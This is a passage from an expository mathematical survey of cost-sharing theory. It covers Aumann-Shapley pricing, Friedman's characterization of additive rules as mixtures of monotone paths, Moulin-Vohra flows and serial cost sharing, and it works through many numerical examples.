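Three of the rules recover the telephone bill because its marginal costs fall in a straight line, but only the uniform average also recovers the second bill. In general, Aumann-Shapley pricing is the only mechanism that satisfies all five axioms (Theorem C).

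Given Theorem A, the proof needs only one good with a demand of 1. For the cost yᵏ, the price is the integral of ktᵏ⁻¹ with respect to μ, and cost sharing requires this price to be 1. Hence the integral of tᵏ⁻¹ must be 1/k for every positive integer k. The uniform measure is the only measure on the interval with these integrals. Samet and Tauman argue more generally that the integrals of F′ with respect to μ and the uniform measure must agree for every smooth F, so the two measures are the same.

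Theorem B keeps the first three axioms, drops cost sharing and strengthens positivity. Prices must now be non-negative whenever costs are non-decreasing near α, whatever happened at lower outputs. The only mechanisms left are

Pᵢ(F, α) = c · ∂F/∂xᵢ(α)

for a constant c ≥ 0. If the price of a single good whose cost is F(x) = x is also required to be 1, then c = 1 and the prices are exactly marginal costs.

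To prove this, take a one-good cost that rises early and is flat near the demand. Both F and −F are non-decreasing near the demand, so the price must be zero. By Theorem A, the price is an integral of F′ with respect to μ, so μ has no weight on the stages where the cost rises. The flat part can be as short as we like, so all the weight must lie at t = 1.

The same example shows how the stronger axiom conflicts with cost sharing. If the first five units of a good cost 10 in total and the next five cost nothing, the axiom sets the price of all ten units at zero and leaves 10 unpaid. Aumann-Shapley pricing charges 1 per unit. Mirman, Tauman and Zang accept that a firm should use marginal values to decide what to produce to maximize its profit, but they recommend Aumann-Shapley prices for finding how much each unit contributed to a total.

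Theorem A also has a counterpart in game theory. Dubey, Neyman and Weber had characterized semivalues, which are values without the efficiency requirement, for non-atomic games. According to Samet and Tauman, the price mechanisms that come from these semivalues are exactly those in Theorem A.

### How four axioms lead to the diagonal

The proof of Theorem A starts with one good and a demand of 1. A smooth cost function with F(0) = 0 is the integral of its derivative, so the price depends only on F′. By additivity and positivity, this dependence is linear and gives a non-negative price whenever F′ is non-negative. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such rule on continuous functions is integration with respect to a unique non-negative measure μ. For any other demand α, measuring the good in units of size α and rescaling the price gives P(F, α) = ∫₀¹ F′(tα) dμ(t).

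Next come powers of linear forms, such as

F(x) = (n₁x₁ + … + nₘxₘ)ᵏ

with positive whole numbers nᵢ. A change of units replaces each nᵢxᵢ with a single quantity, and the cost then depends only on the sum of the quantities. By consistency, all goods have the same price in the new units, which is the one-good price of yᵏ at the total n₁α₁ + … + nₘαₘ. By rescaling, the price of good i in its old units is nᵢ times as large. By the chain rule, this is the integral in Theorem A. If some nᵢ is zero, replace it with a small positive number and let that number shrink. The price of good i shrinks with it, so a good that does not affect the cost pays nothing.

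Every polynomial that vanishes at zero is a combination of such powers, so additivity takes care of the third step. The simplest case is

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²]

which is essentially the identity that Aumann and Shapley had used for products of measures. Take demands of (1, 2), where the cost is 2, and assume cost sharing as well. The square of the sum is 9, and consistency splits it into 3 and 6. The other two squares are 1 and 4, and each falls entirely on its own good. Good 1 therefore pays ½(3 − 1) = 1 and good 2 pays ½(6 − 4) = 1. The axioms force the shares (1, 1), with no mention of a path or an integral.

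The familiar bill x₁x₂² needs cubes:

x₁x₂² = ⅙[(x₁ + 2x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ + x₁³ − 6x₂³]

If we measure good 2 in half-units for the first cube, its demand becomes 4, so the value of 125 is split between the goods in the ratio 1 to 4.

| Term | Value at (1, 2) | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + 2x₂)³ | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| −2(x₁ + x₂)³ | −54 | −18 | −36 |
| x₁³ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −6x₂³ | −48 | 0 | −48 |
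| Sum | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Sum divided by 6 | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |

These are the shares that the straight-line integral gave.

The last step extends the formula from polynomials to all smooth cost functions. For any such F and any small ε > 0, there is a polynomial p whose partial derivatives are all within ε of those of F everywhere between zero and the demands. Let R = x₁ + … + xₘ. Then εR + (F − p) and εR − (F − p) are both non-decreasing, so neither has a negative price. The price of F − p therefore lies between −ε and ε times the price of R. As ε goes to zero, the prices of the polynomials approach the price of F and their integrals approach the integral for F, so the formula holds for F.

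Proving Theorem C alone does not require all of this work. Cost sharing makes the price of a single good equal to its average cost, so the one-good case does not need the Riesz theorem. Positivity is then needed mainly for limits, and the argument for polynomials relies mostly on the other four axioms.

### Four axioms or five, consumer demand and fixed costs

Mirman and Tauman use the same five axioms as Samet and Tauman. Billera and Heath prove that exactly one procedure satisfies a set of four desirable properties. The difference in number doesn't matter mathematically, because one condition can replace both rescaling and consistency. This condition requires that if F(x) = G(n₁x₁ + … + nₘxₘ), the price of good i under F is nᵢ times the price under G at the corresponding total. The proof above uses the two axioms only in this combined form. Young later obtained the same prices from a monotonicity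 condition, without assuming additivity.

Mirman and Tauman also address the problem that a mechanism computes prices for given demands, but customers who see the prices may change what they buy. In the one-good version of the telephone example, with cost 20y − y², the Aumann-Shapley price at output y is the average cost, 20 − y. Suppose customers buy 13 − p/2 units at price p. Planning for 4 units gives a price of 16, at which customers want 5 units. Planning for 5 gives a price of 15 and a demand of 5.5. These adjustments converge to 6 units at a price of 14, where planned output equals demand. Mirman and Tauman prove that such an equilibrium exists for a general class of cost functions, without comparing one consumer's satisfaction with another's.

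The theorem excludes fixed costs because it requires F(0) = 0. Mirman, Tauman and Zang show that the axioms contradict one another if one simply adds a fixed cost K. If the cost is x₁ + x₂ + K and the demands are (1, 1), consistency requires equal prices, so each good's price covers half of K. But the cost can also be split into x₁ and x₂ + K. The second part does not depend on good 1, so the price of good 2 alone must cover it, and additivity then puts all of K on good 2.

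They solve this by weakening additivity. When the variable cost is a sum of two parts, they require only that the fixed cost can be divided between the parts so that the parts' prices sum to the prices for the whole, and that the part with the larger variable cost gets at least as much of the fixed cost. Only one rule satisfies this axiom and the other four. It computes Aumann-Shapley prices for the variable cost and raises them all by the same percentage. If the telephone system in the example also had a fixed charge of 36, half its variable cost of 72, the prices would rise by half, from 14 and 8 to 21 and 12.

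### Whole units and potentials

Rescaling and differentiation both require divisible goods. When goods come only in whole units, Sprumont's rule treats each unit as a player and charges each agent the sum of the Shapley values of the units that agent demands. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, Sprumont's working paper on this discrete case, characterizes the rule by additivity, dummy and No Merging or Splitting, the property that agents never gain by splitting or merging their demands.

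The Shapley-Shubik method fails this test for the bill x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2). If one customer orders both units of good 2, that customer pays 2. If two customers order one unit each, there are three players, and the two customers pay 7/6 each, or 7/3 in total. They would save 1/3 by ordering under one name. If every unit is a player, the two units cost 7/3 no matter who orders them.

No Merging or Splitting plays the same role as consistency and rescaling do for divisible goods, and it gives a more practical reason for the rule. Consistency is based on the idea that identical goods should have identical prices, whereas under No Merging or Splitting, customers have no reason to form buying groups or create dummy accounts just to lower their bills.

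McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004), in *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices*, return to divisible goods and take a different route. They develop the idea of a potential, which also exists for finite games. A potential is a single function Φ of the demands whose partial derivatives are the prices. If the prices cover the cost at every level of demand, then

Σᵢ αᵢ ∂Φ/∂αᵢ(α) = F(α)

On the line from zero to α, this equation says that Φ(tα) changes at the rate F(tα)/t. Setting Φ(0) = 0 and integrating gives

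Φ(α) = ∫₀¹ F(tα)/t dt

and differentiating with respect to αᵢ gives ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(tα) dt, the Aumann-Shapley price. For x₁x₂² the potential is α₁α₂²/3. Its partial derivatives at (1, 2) are both 4/3, as before.

This derivation replaces additivity and rescaling with the assumption that the prices come from a potential. In economic terms, an increase in the demand for good 2 must change the price of good 1 at the same rate as an increase in the demand for good 1 changes the price of good 2. In the example, both rates are 2α₂/3. Whether fairness requires this condition is debatable, but together with cost sharing it leads to the same prices.

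McLean and colleagues use "consistency" to mean a condition on reduced cost functions, rather than equal prices for equivalent goods. A reduced cost function gives the cost that remains after subtracting the shares of some goods. For x₁x₂² with the demand for good 2 fixed at 2, the total cost is 4x₁ and good 2's share is 8x₁/3. The reduced cost of good 1 is the remaining 4x₁/3, so pricing good 1 on its own gives 4/3 per unit, the same as its original price. A rule is consistent if the remaining goods always keep their original prices when they are priced using the reduced cost function. They use this condition to characterize both the ordinary Aumann-Shapley prices and weighted versions of them, which need not treat goods symmetrically.

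## Friedman's theorem: additive cost-sharing rules are mixtures of paths

The 1982 theorems rely on scale invariance and proportionality to single out the straight-line path. Additivity and dummy alone allow many other rules. Friedman's theorem shows that every such rule either follows a path along which no output ever falls or averages over several such paths.

Friedman (1997), in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, first showed that every additive rule that satisfies the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. A 1999 working paper applied this result to groups of customers that gain or lose members, and Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof.

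### The statement and its assumptions

Fix a list of demands α = (α₁, …, αₙ). The theorem concerns cost functions that are continuously differentiable, never fall when an output rises, and equal zero at zero. A rule gives each good a share of the cost C(α), and no share may be negative. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies additivity, dummy and completeness if and only if it is a mixture of monotone path methods. In symbols,

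φᵢ(C) = E[∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt]

where E is the average over a random monotone path γ from zero to α. The distribution of γ may depend on α, but the same distribution has to serve every cost function. A rule that picked whichever path was cheapest for good 1 would violate additivity, because the cheapest path for a sum of two costs need not be the cheapest for either of them.

It is easy to show that monotone path methods have all these properties and that averaging preserves them. The converse, that every method with these properties is an average of monotone path methods, is harder to prove and relies on shares being non-negative. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of a cost share, not one of the axioms.

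### From marginal costs to a flow

The first step shows that good i's share depends only on its own marginal cost. Suppose two cost functions C and D have the same marginal cost of good i everywhere. They then differ by a function h of the other outputs, so C = D + h. The function h may fall in places, so let g be a multiple of the sum of the other outputs, large enough that g + h never falls. Now

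C + g = D + (g + h)

and both g and g + h are genuine cost functions that do not involve good i. By dummy, they add nothing to its share, so additivity gives good i the same share of C as of D.

Non-negativity ensures that good i's share does not fall when its marginal cost rises. If good i's marginal cost is at least as high under C as under D, then C − D + g is non-decreasing for a large enough g, and good i's share of it cannot be negative. By additivity, good i pays at least as much under C as under D.

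Two things follow. Additivity alone implies that half the cost means half the share, and likewise for every other fraction. An irrational multiple lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so the inequality settles that case too. This is why Friedman can assume additivity where the neural-network literature assumes linearity, a difference that Lundstrom and colleagues point out. The inequality also means that a small change in marginal cost changes the share only slightly. Good i's share is therefore a positive linear functional of its marginal cost, and the Riesz theorem, which also appeared in the 1982 proof, turns it into an integral:

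φᵢ(C) = ∫ ∂C/∂xᵢ dμᵢ

Here μᵢ is a non-negative measure on the box of outputs between zero and α. Each good has its own measure, which may place weight anywhere in the box, whereas the 1982 proof used a single measure on the diagonal for all goods. If the cost function is xᵢ, good i's share is αᵢ and its marginal cost is 1, so the total weight of μᵢ is αᵢ.

The second step uses completeness, which now reads

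Σᵢ ∫ ∂C/∂xᵢ dμᵢ = C(α) − C(0)

for every C. Think of μᵢ as the amount of fluid moving in direction i at each place in the box. The equation then means that one unit of fluid enters at zero and leaves at α, and that none appears or disappears in between. To check this for a small region inside the box, take a function that equals 1 well inside the region and falls smoothly to zero at its edge. It is not a cost function, but it is the difference of two. The right side of the equation is zero, so as much fluid enters the region as leaves it. And since the measures are non-negative, fluid moves only toward higher outputs.

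The last step splits the flow into paths. On a grid, a walk that starts at zero and follows edges carrying fluid always reaches α, because whatever enters a point along the way must leave it. We find the edge of this path that carries the least fluid and subtract that amount from every edge of the path. This empties at least one edge, so repeating the procedure eventually removes all the fluid. The amount removed along each path is its weight. For divisible goods, one can apply this procedure to finer and finer grids. Every monotone path from zero to α has the same length, α₁ + … + αₙ, when measured along the axes, and this bound guarantees that a suitable sequence of the mixtures has a limit.

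For the cost function x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2), the Aumann-Shapley method sends all the flow along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 2), while the Shapley-Shubik method sends half along each of the two paths that follow the edges of the rectangle between those points.

Game theorists obtained a parallel result by dropping symmetry from the axioms for a value. *Value theory without symmetry* (Haimanko 2000) defines path values by giving players independent random arrival times, as in the proof of Owen's formula, but lets the distribution of these times differ between players. If each player belongs to a type with infinitely many members, and the value treats players of the same type alike, then the value must be a random mixture of path values. A second paper, in *Mathematics of Operations Research* (Haimanko 2000), extended this to non-atomic games. If each good's units form one type, the goods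 may arrive at different speeds, whereas Aumann and Shapley's full symmetry axiom restricts the path to the diagonal.

### Demands of two units and one

In *The additivity and dummy axioms in the discrete cost sharing model*, Wang (1999) proved the corresponding theorem for goods that come in whole units. The paths then run along the edges of a grid. Each step adds one unit of one good, and the resulting rise in cost is charged to that good.

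With demands (2, 1), the grid has six points and seven edges. The three monotone paths differ only in when the single unit of good 2 is added. Swapping the goods in the earlier cost function gives x₁²x₂, which equals 1 at (1, 1) and 4 at (2, 1).

| Position of good 2 | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 |
| Between the two units of good 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Last | 0 | 4 |

We can prove the theorem by hand here. Suppose the firm's only cost is a machine priced at 1, which it must buy once output reaches some threshold. Let a be good 1's share of this cost when the threshold is one unit of each good, and let b be its share when the threshold is the full order of three units.

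| The firm needs the machine for | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unit of each good | a | 1 − a |
| All three units | b | 1 − b |
| Any two units | 1 + a − b | b − a |

The third row follows from additivity. At every point of the grid, the costs in the second and third rows add up to the cost in the first row plus the cost of a machine that the firm needs for two units of good 1. The dummy axiom assigns the full cost of that machine to good 1.

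Since good 2's share in the third row cannot be negative, b is at least a. So a, b − a and 1 − b are non-negative and add up to 1. They are the weights of the three paths. The remaining thresholds on this grid involve only one good or follow from these by additivity, and every cost function is a sum of machines at various prices. For example, the cost function x₁²x₂ is the first machine at a price of 1 plus the second at a price of 3, so good 1's share is a + 3b.

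Without non-negativity, the proof fails at that inequality. Let a = 1 and b = 0, so that good 1 is charged for the first machine and good 2 for the second. The shares of the bill are then (1, 3), and neither is negative. But when any two units require the machine, the shares are (2, −1), although the total cost is 1. The weights on the three paths would have to be 1, −1 and 1, so the rule is not a mixture, even though it satisfies additivity, dummy and completeness.

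Some problems, however, call for negative shares. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, describe a pipeline that crosses a country with no customers of its own. If the country refuses transit, customers beyond it must use a more expensive route. A reasonable rule may therefore pay the country for its cooperation. Bahel and Trudeau still represent the rules for such problems by a unit flow, assuming additivity, a modified dummy axiom and the condition that an agent's share must not fall when the agent's own units become more expensive to supply. This last condition directly gives the inequality that non-negativity gave in Friedman's setting.

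### A large family of rules

On the grid for (2, 1), the Shapley-Shubik method gives the first and last paths a weight of 1/2 each and divides the bill as (2, 2). The discrete Aumann-Shapley rule gives all three paths a weight of 1/3 and divides it as (7/3, 5/3). Other weights can produce any division from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The axioms in Friedman's theorem therefore allow any division of this bill and only link it to the divisions of other bills.

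Singling out one member of the family requires further axioms. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* uses No Merging or Splitting, which leaves only the equal weights. Friedman and Moulin use a pair of axioms to single out the straight-line path.

The representation is still useful for finding the limits of what a rule can do. An average is never below its smallest term, so some single path charges good 2 as little as any mixture does. Friedman notes more generally that any concave function of the rule is minimized by some single path, so optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system along the best route, can find it. In one application, more of one good raises the marginal cost of the others, so a good is charged less when it comes earlier in the order. For such costs, Friedman characterizes the averages over orders as the rules that minimize the agents' payments according to a ranking of the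 agents.

Under a single path, cost shares depend only on marginal costs along that path, while a mixture can make them respond to changes in more of the box. Friedman considers a strict version of marginality, the principle that an agent's share should follow the agent's marginal cost. None of the standard methods satisfies this strict version, but Friedman constructs two new methods that do, each from an infinite sum of paths.

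### Different mixtures with the same flow

Two different mixtures of paths can give the same rule. The grid for (2, 1) is too small to show this, but the grid for (2, 2) is large enough. In the paths below, 1 means a unit of good 1 and 2 means a unit of good 2. The paths 1212 and 2121 both pass through the point (1, 1), and swapping the parts after that point gives 1221 and 2112. For the bill x₁x₂², which is now 8, the shares are as follows.

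| Path | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1212 | 1 | 7 |
| 2121 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 5 |
| 1221 | 4 | 4 |
| 2112 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 |

The averages agree for every cost function because both pairs of paths send half a unit of flow along each of the same eight edges, and the shares depend only on the flow through each edge. For divisible goods, any two paths that meet can exchange their tails in the same way.

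In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) note that under the dummy axiom the flow itself is unique. It determines how often a rule serves good 1 first, since that is the flow on the first edge, but it may not determine how often the rule uses the order 1212.

### Flows without the dummy axiom

Moulin and Vohra's main theorem drops the dummy axiom. Additive rules with non-negative shares still correspond to unit flows on the grid, but the flow along each edge can be divided among several agents. When a step adds a unit of good 1, a rule may charge some or all of the extra cost to good 2.

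Postage illustrates why someone might want an additive rule that violates dummy. Rural and urban letters cost different amounts to deliver, but their senders pay the same price. A rule that divides the total cost in proportion to demand likewise charges every agent the same price per unit. It is additive, but it violates dummy because agents pay even if their own demand costs nothing to serve.

The basic rules are now labelled chains instead of paths. A chain goes from zero to the demands in upward jumps of any size, which can raise several goods at once. Each jump is labelled with one agent, who pays the entire increase in cost. Consecutive jumps must have different labels, since otherwise they could be merged. Proportional division at (2, 1) is a mixture of two chains, each with a single jump from zero to (2, 1). The chain labelled with agent 1 has weight 2/3, and the one labelled with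 agent 2 has weight 1/3.

This grid has 16 labelled chains but only three paths, so dummy removes most of the basic rules. Moulin and Vohra prove that a condition that looks weaker removes exactly the same ones. It requires that when all agents but one cost nothing to serve, the remaining agent pays the whole bill. If a mixture of chains satisfies this condition, every chain in it must too, because an average of non-negative divisions gives the whole bill to one agent only if each division does. Applying the condition to costs that rise from 0 to 1 when a single good reaches a threshold shows that each jump in the chain can raise only the good of the agent who pays for it, so the chain is a path.

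### Scale invariance and paths in the unit cube

Friedman's theorem treats each list of demands separately. A rule could serve good 1 first when its demand is below 10 and good 2 first otherwise, and it would still satisfy every axiom so far. Scale invariance rules this out. By choosing suitable units, we can turn any list of positive demands into (1, …, 1). A single path g in the unit cube then determines the path for all positive demands:

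γ(t) = (α₁g₁(t), …, αₙgₙ(t))

Friedman shows that paths of this form generate all the scale-invariant rules. A rule can still mix many of these paths, but the weights no longer change with the demands. For attribution, Sun and Sundararajan use the same construction with an arbitrary starting point. They stretch one path in the unit cube to fit the box between the initial and final values.

This still leaves infinitely many rules. For two goods, take g(t) = (t, tᵏ) with any k > 0. At demands (1, 2), the outputs are t and 2tᵏ, so good 1's share of x₁x₂² is

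∫₀¹ 4t²ᵏ dt = 4/(2k + 1)

On the straight line, where k = 1, good 1 pays 4/3. With k = 2, good 2 starts more slowly and good 1 pays only 4/5. Measuring good 2 in half-units doesn't change the shares for any k. Proportionality, however, distinguishes between these paths. For the cost (x₁ + x₂)³, it requires shares of (9, 18), but the path with k = 2 gives (6.4, 20.6).

### Consistency between large and small groups

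Consistency links a problem with three agents to one with two, which neither the theorem nor scale invariance does. In its standard form, based on reduced cost functions, it requires that the agents who remain keep their shares when others pay and leave. The 1999 paper also introduces dummy consistency, a weaker condition that applies when the agent who leaves is a dummy. Friedman proves that dummy consistency implies consistency for additive rules that satisfy demand monotonicity.

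A sufficient condition for consistency is that an associative path generates the rule. The straight line and the serial path show where the name comes from. Write t ∘ x for the output, at stage t, of a good with demand x. On the straight line t ∘ x is tx, and on the serial path it is the smaller of t and x. Both operations satisfy

s ∘ (t ∘ x) = (s ∘ t) ∘ x

so a good whose demand is cut to its level at stage t still moves through levels of its original path. On both paths, a good's output also depends only on the stage and on its own demand, and the departure of a dummy does not disturb the other goods. In a companion paper, Friedman, in *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing*, shows that separable paths are enough for a weak form of consistency and associative paths for the standard form. The Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial methods are all consistent in both senses,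 as are their weighted versions.

Consistency can also extend a two-agent rule to any number of agents. Friedman proves that the Aumann-Shapley and serial methods are each the only consistent additive extension of their two-agent versions. The flow picture shows why. If good 3 is a dummy, the shares of goods 1 and 2 depend only on how those two outputs move together. If the two-agent rule follows the straight line, both goods are always at the same fraction of their demands. Dummy consistency requires the same of every pair of goods in the larger problem, so all three goods must rise together along the straight line.

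For two agents, the Shapley-Shubik method mixes two paths, and each good comes first half the time. This doesn't determine the mixture for three goods. Averaging over all six orders puts each good in a pair ahead of the other half the time, but so does using only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, with a weight of 1/2 each. In the patent game, the six orders gave (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The two orders give (1/2, 1/2, 0), because player 2 completes the first coalition with a product to sell in one order and player 1 does in the other. One factory owner therefore receives half the value and the other receives nothing, although the two are interchangeable.

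Requiring equal treatment excludes this extension. The 1999 paper describes the Shapley-Shubik method as the only symmetric consistent extension, while the 2004 article describes it as the only one that is both anonymous (relabeling the agents does not matter) and scale invariant. Under dummy consistency, anonymity alone does not single out the Shapley-Shubik method. For example, a rule could serve agents from the smallest demand to the largest half the time and in the reverse order the other half, breaking ties at random. This rule treats all agents alike, agrees with the Shapley-Shubik method for every pair, and gives the same shares after a dummy leaves. But it is not scale invariant, because measuring one good in kilograms instead of tons can change which demand is largest and therefore change everyone's share.

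## Serial cost sharing, a rule that follows a different path

The serial method also depends on units of measurement. This was not a problem in the setting for which Moulin and Shenker proposed it in 1992, because the agents all demand the same good and their demands can be measured in the same unit.

### One shared good

Suppose the cost C(s) depends only on total output s, and label the agents so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. Agent 1 pays 1/n of the cost of nx₁, the total if everyone demanded as little as agent 1. Then the other agents' demands rise to x₂, and those n − 1 agents split the extra cost equally. Agent 2 is now fully served and stops paying, the rest rise to x₃, and so on. If yᵢ is agent i's share and sᵢ = x₁ + … + xᵢ₋₁ + (n − i + 1)xᵢ is the total output at stage i, then

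yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + [C(sᵢ) − C(sᵢ₋₁)]/(n − i + 1)

with y₀ and s₀ both zero.

Say the cost function is C(s) = s² and two agents demand 1 and 2 units. If both demanded 1, the cost would be 4, so each pays 2 for the first unit. Agent 2's second unit raises the cost from 4 to 9, and agent 2 pays all of this increase, so the shares are (2, 7). Average-cost pricing, which charges everyone the same price per unit, gives (3, 6). With a third agent who demands 4, total demand at the three stages is 3, 5 and 7, the costs are 9, 25 and 49, and the serial shares are (3, 11, 35).

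Téjédo and Truchon (2001) recount in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts* that two conditions are enough to derive the formula. Agents with equal demands must pay equal shares, and an agent's share must not depend on the size of any larger demand. In the example, lowering agent 2's demand from 2 to 1 therefore cannot change what agent 1 pays. At (1, 1) the total cost is 4 and each agent pays 2, so agent 1 also pays 2 at (1, 2), and agent 2 pays the rest.

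The second condition protects agents with small demands. If agent 2 asks for 9 units instead of 2, the total cost rises from 9 to 100. Agent 1 still pays 2 under the serial rule but would pay 10 under average-cost pricing. When marginal cost rises with output, the rule also caps every agent's bill at C(nxᵢ)/n, an equal share of the cost if all n agents demanded xᵢ. Agent 2 therefore pays at most C(4)/2 = 8 for two units, whatever agent 1 demands.

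With bulk discounts, the same condition disadvantages the small agent. Suppose the first two units cost 1 each and further units are free. At demands (1, 2), the bill is 2, and the serial rule splits it equally, although agent 2 receives twice as much. Average-cost pricing would charge agent 1 only 2/3.

In *Average Cost Pricing versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1994) compare the two rules by their axioms and characterize average-cost pricing by additivity and monotonicity in the cost function. Monotonicity requires that no share fall when the cost function rises, and the serial rule violates it. For example, if agent 1 demands one unit and agent 2 demands two, raising the cost of two units from 4 to 6 while the cost of three stays at 9 changes their serial shares from (2, 7) to (3, 6). Agent 2 pays less although no cost has fallen.

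Their characterization of the serial rule relies mainly on additivity and an axiom called Free Lunch, which exempts an agent from payment if n copies of that agent's demand would cost nothing. For example, suppose two units are free and a third costs 1. At demands (1, 2), agent 1 pays nothing because two copies of its demand would be free. Average-cost pricing would charge agent 1 a third of the total cost.

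### Agents who choose their demands

People who know how they will be charged may change what they ask for. Suppose the cost is s², each unit is worth 4 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, and each agent maximizes value minus payment.

Under the serial rule, agent 2's marginal payment is at most 4x₂, whatever agent 1 demands. This is less than 6 whenever x₂ is below 1.5, so agent 2 will demand at least 1.5. Agent 1 can work this out, and then has a single best choice. While agent 1's demand is the smaller one, its marginal payment is 4x₁, which reaches 4 at x₁ = 1. Agent 2, expecting this, faces a marginal payment of 2(1 + x₂), which reaches 6 at x₂ = 2. The agents therefore demand (1, 2) and pay (2, 7).

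A game that agents can solve by discarding bad choices in this way is called dominance solvable. Moulin and Shenker prove that serial cost sharing has this property whenever the technology has decreasing returns and preferences are convex and monotonic (roughly, agents like variety and always prefer more output and lower payments). At the resulting equilibrium, no group of agents can gain by changing their demands together. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its demand alone. Moulin and Shenker also show that serial cost sharing is the only smooth mechanism with a unique Nash equilibrium for all such preferences.

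Average-cost pricing also happens to have a unique equilibrium in this example, at (2/3, 8/3). Agent 2's large demand raises the price for both agents, and agent 1 responds by buying less. Agent 1's net gain is then 4/9, compared with 2 under the serial rule. Agent 2 gains 64/9 instead of 5, and the combined gain is about 7.6 instead of 7. The serial rule therefore doesn't always produce the largest total benefit, but it protects agent 1, and its equilibrium stays unique when preferences are more complicated than these.

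### The serial path for different goods

When each agent demands a different good, the cost may no longer depend on a single total. Friedman and Moulin extend the rule by using the serial path,

γᵢ(t) = min(t, xᵢ)

To check that this gives the original rule when the goods are interchangeable, take C = (x₁ + x₂)² at demands (1, 2). Both marginal costs are 2(x₁ + x₂). Until t = 1 both outputs equal t, so each agent pays ∫₀¹ 4t dt = 2. After that only good 2 grows, and agent 2 pays a further

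∫₁² 2(1 + t) dt = 5

The shares are (2, 7), as before. A larger demand for good 2 would only extend the path after good 1 had reached its demand, so agent 1's share would not change. The path also gives equal shares to interchangeable goods with equal demands, so symmetry alone does not single out the straight line.

Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, relates these paths to rationing, the problem of dividing a limited amount of one good among people whose total claims exceed it. Suppose there are 1.5 units to divide between claims of 1 and 2. Proportional rationing gives (0.5, 1). Uniform rationing gives everyone the same amount unless someone's claim is smaller, so here it gives (0.75, 0.75). Priority rationing serves one person first, so it gives (1, 0.5) or (0, 1.5), depending on who is first.

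A path from zero to the demands contains one such division for every total along the way. Proportional rationing gives the straight line, uniform rationing gives the serial path, and a random order of priority gives the Shapley-Shubik method. Choosing an additive cost-sharing rule therefore amounts to choosing how to ration every total smaller than the sum of the demands.

### Friedman and Moulin's theorem

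Friedman and Moulin assume additivity and dummy and study four further axioms. Three are familiar: scale invariance, proportionality (which they call "average cost pricing for homogeneous goods") and demand monotonicity, under which an agent's share never falls when its demand rises. The fourth, the upper bound for homogeneous goods, applies when the cost depends only on total output. It caps agent i's share at C(nxᵢ), the total cost if all n agents demanded as much as agent i.

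| Axioms added to additivity and dummy | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Weighted averages over orders |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial method only |
| Scale invariance and proportionality | Aumann-Shapley method only |
| Scale invariance and the upper bound | None |
| Demand monotonicity and proportionality | None |
| Proportionality and the upper bound | None |

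An additive rule with the dummy property can satisfy at most two of the four axioms, because any three include two that no rule satisfies together.

Simple cost functions show why the three cases are impossible. These functions have jumps and kinks, but smooth functions with steep rises and rounded corners would work equally well. In the first case, two units are free and each further unit costs 1. At demands (1, 2), the bill is 1. The upper bound for agent 1 is C(2) = 0, but proportionality requires agent 1 to pay a third of the bill, so the two conditions contradict each other.

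The same cost function shows why scale invariance conflicts with the upper bound. Agent 1 pays nothing at demands (1, 2) only if every path in the mixture completes good 1 by the time total output reaches 2. Each path must therefore pass through (1, 1), where good 1 is complete and good 2 is half complete. By the same reasoning, at demands (2, 1) good 2 must be complete when good 1 is half complete. Scale invariance requires the mixture of paths to be the same for both problems when each output is measured as a fraction of its demand. No path can meet both requirements, because outputs never fall along these paths.

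The conflict between demand monotonicity and proportionality is slightly harder to show. Suppose the firm must buy a machine for 1 once it makes at least one unit of each good. At demands (1, 1), this is the same as needing the machine once total output reaches two units, so proportionality charges each agent 1/2. Now suppose agent 1's demand rises to 4. We can find when good 2 must be produced by returning to the cost function with two free units. Five units cost 3, and proportionality charges agent 2 one fifth of that, or 3/5. This charge equals the average amount of good 2 produced after total output passes 2.

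Agent 2 demands only one unit, so on paths with a combined weight of at least 3/5, part of that unit must still be unproduced at that point. Good 1 has already passed one unit on those paths, and completing good 2 then triggers the purchase of the machine, so agent 2 pays for it. This makes agent 2's share of the machine's cost at least 3/5 and leaves agent 1 with at most 2/5. Agent 1 has raised its demand from 1 to 4 but pays less than the original 1/2, which violates demand monotonicity.

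The positive results rely on Friedman's earlier result that mixtures of demand-monotonic paths generate all the demand-monotonic rules. Under scale invariance, a larger demand for good 1 stretches the whole path in the direction of that good. Suppose the path for two goods crosses the interior of the rectangle of outputs, and good 1 has a positive marginal cost only in a small patch around a point on the path there. A larger demand for good 1 can then move the path off the patch, so that agent 1's share falls to zero. A path along the edges avoids this problem because the longer edge still contains the old one. Such a path completes one good before starting the other, so the only remaining rules are those that follow an order of the goods and averages of those rules.

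If the upper bound replaces scale invariance, every path must complete the smaller demand just as the larger one reaches the same level. Demand monotonicity requires the rule to keep this stretch of the path when demands grow. Applying the argument at every level t shows that the two outputs must stay equal until one is complete, which is the serial path.

### A larger demand and a smaller bill

The Aumann-Shapley method satisfies scale invariance and proportionality, so the theorem implies that it must violate demand monotonicity for some cost function. One example is

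C(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)

with C = 0 at zero. Doubling both outputs doubles this cost, so marginal costs are constant along every straight line from zero. The price of good 1 is therefore simply its marginal cost at the demands, x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)².

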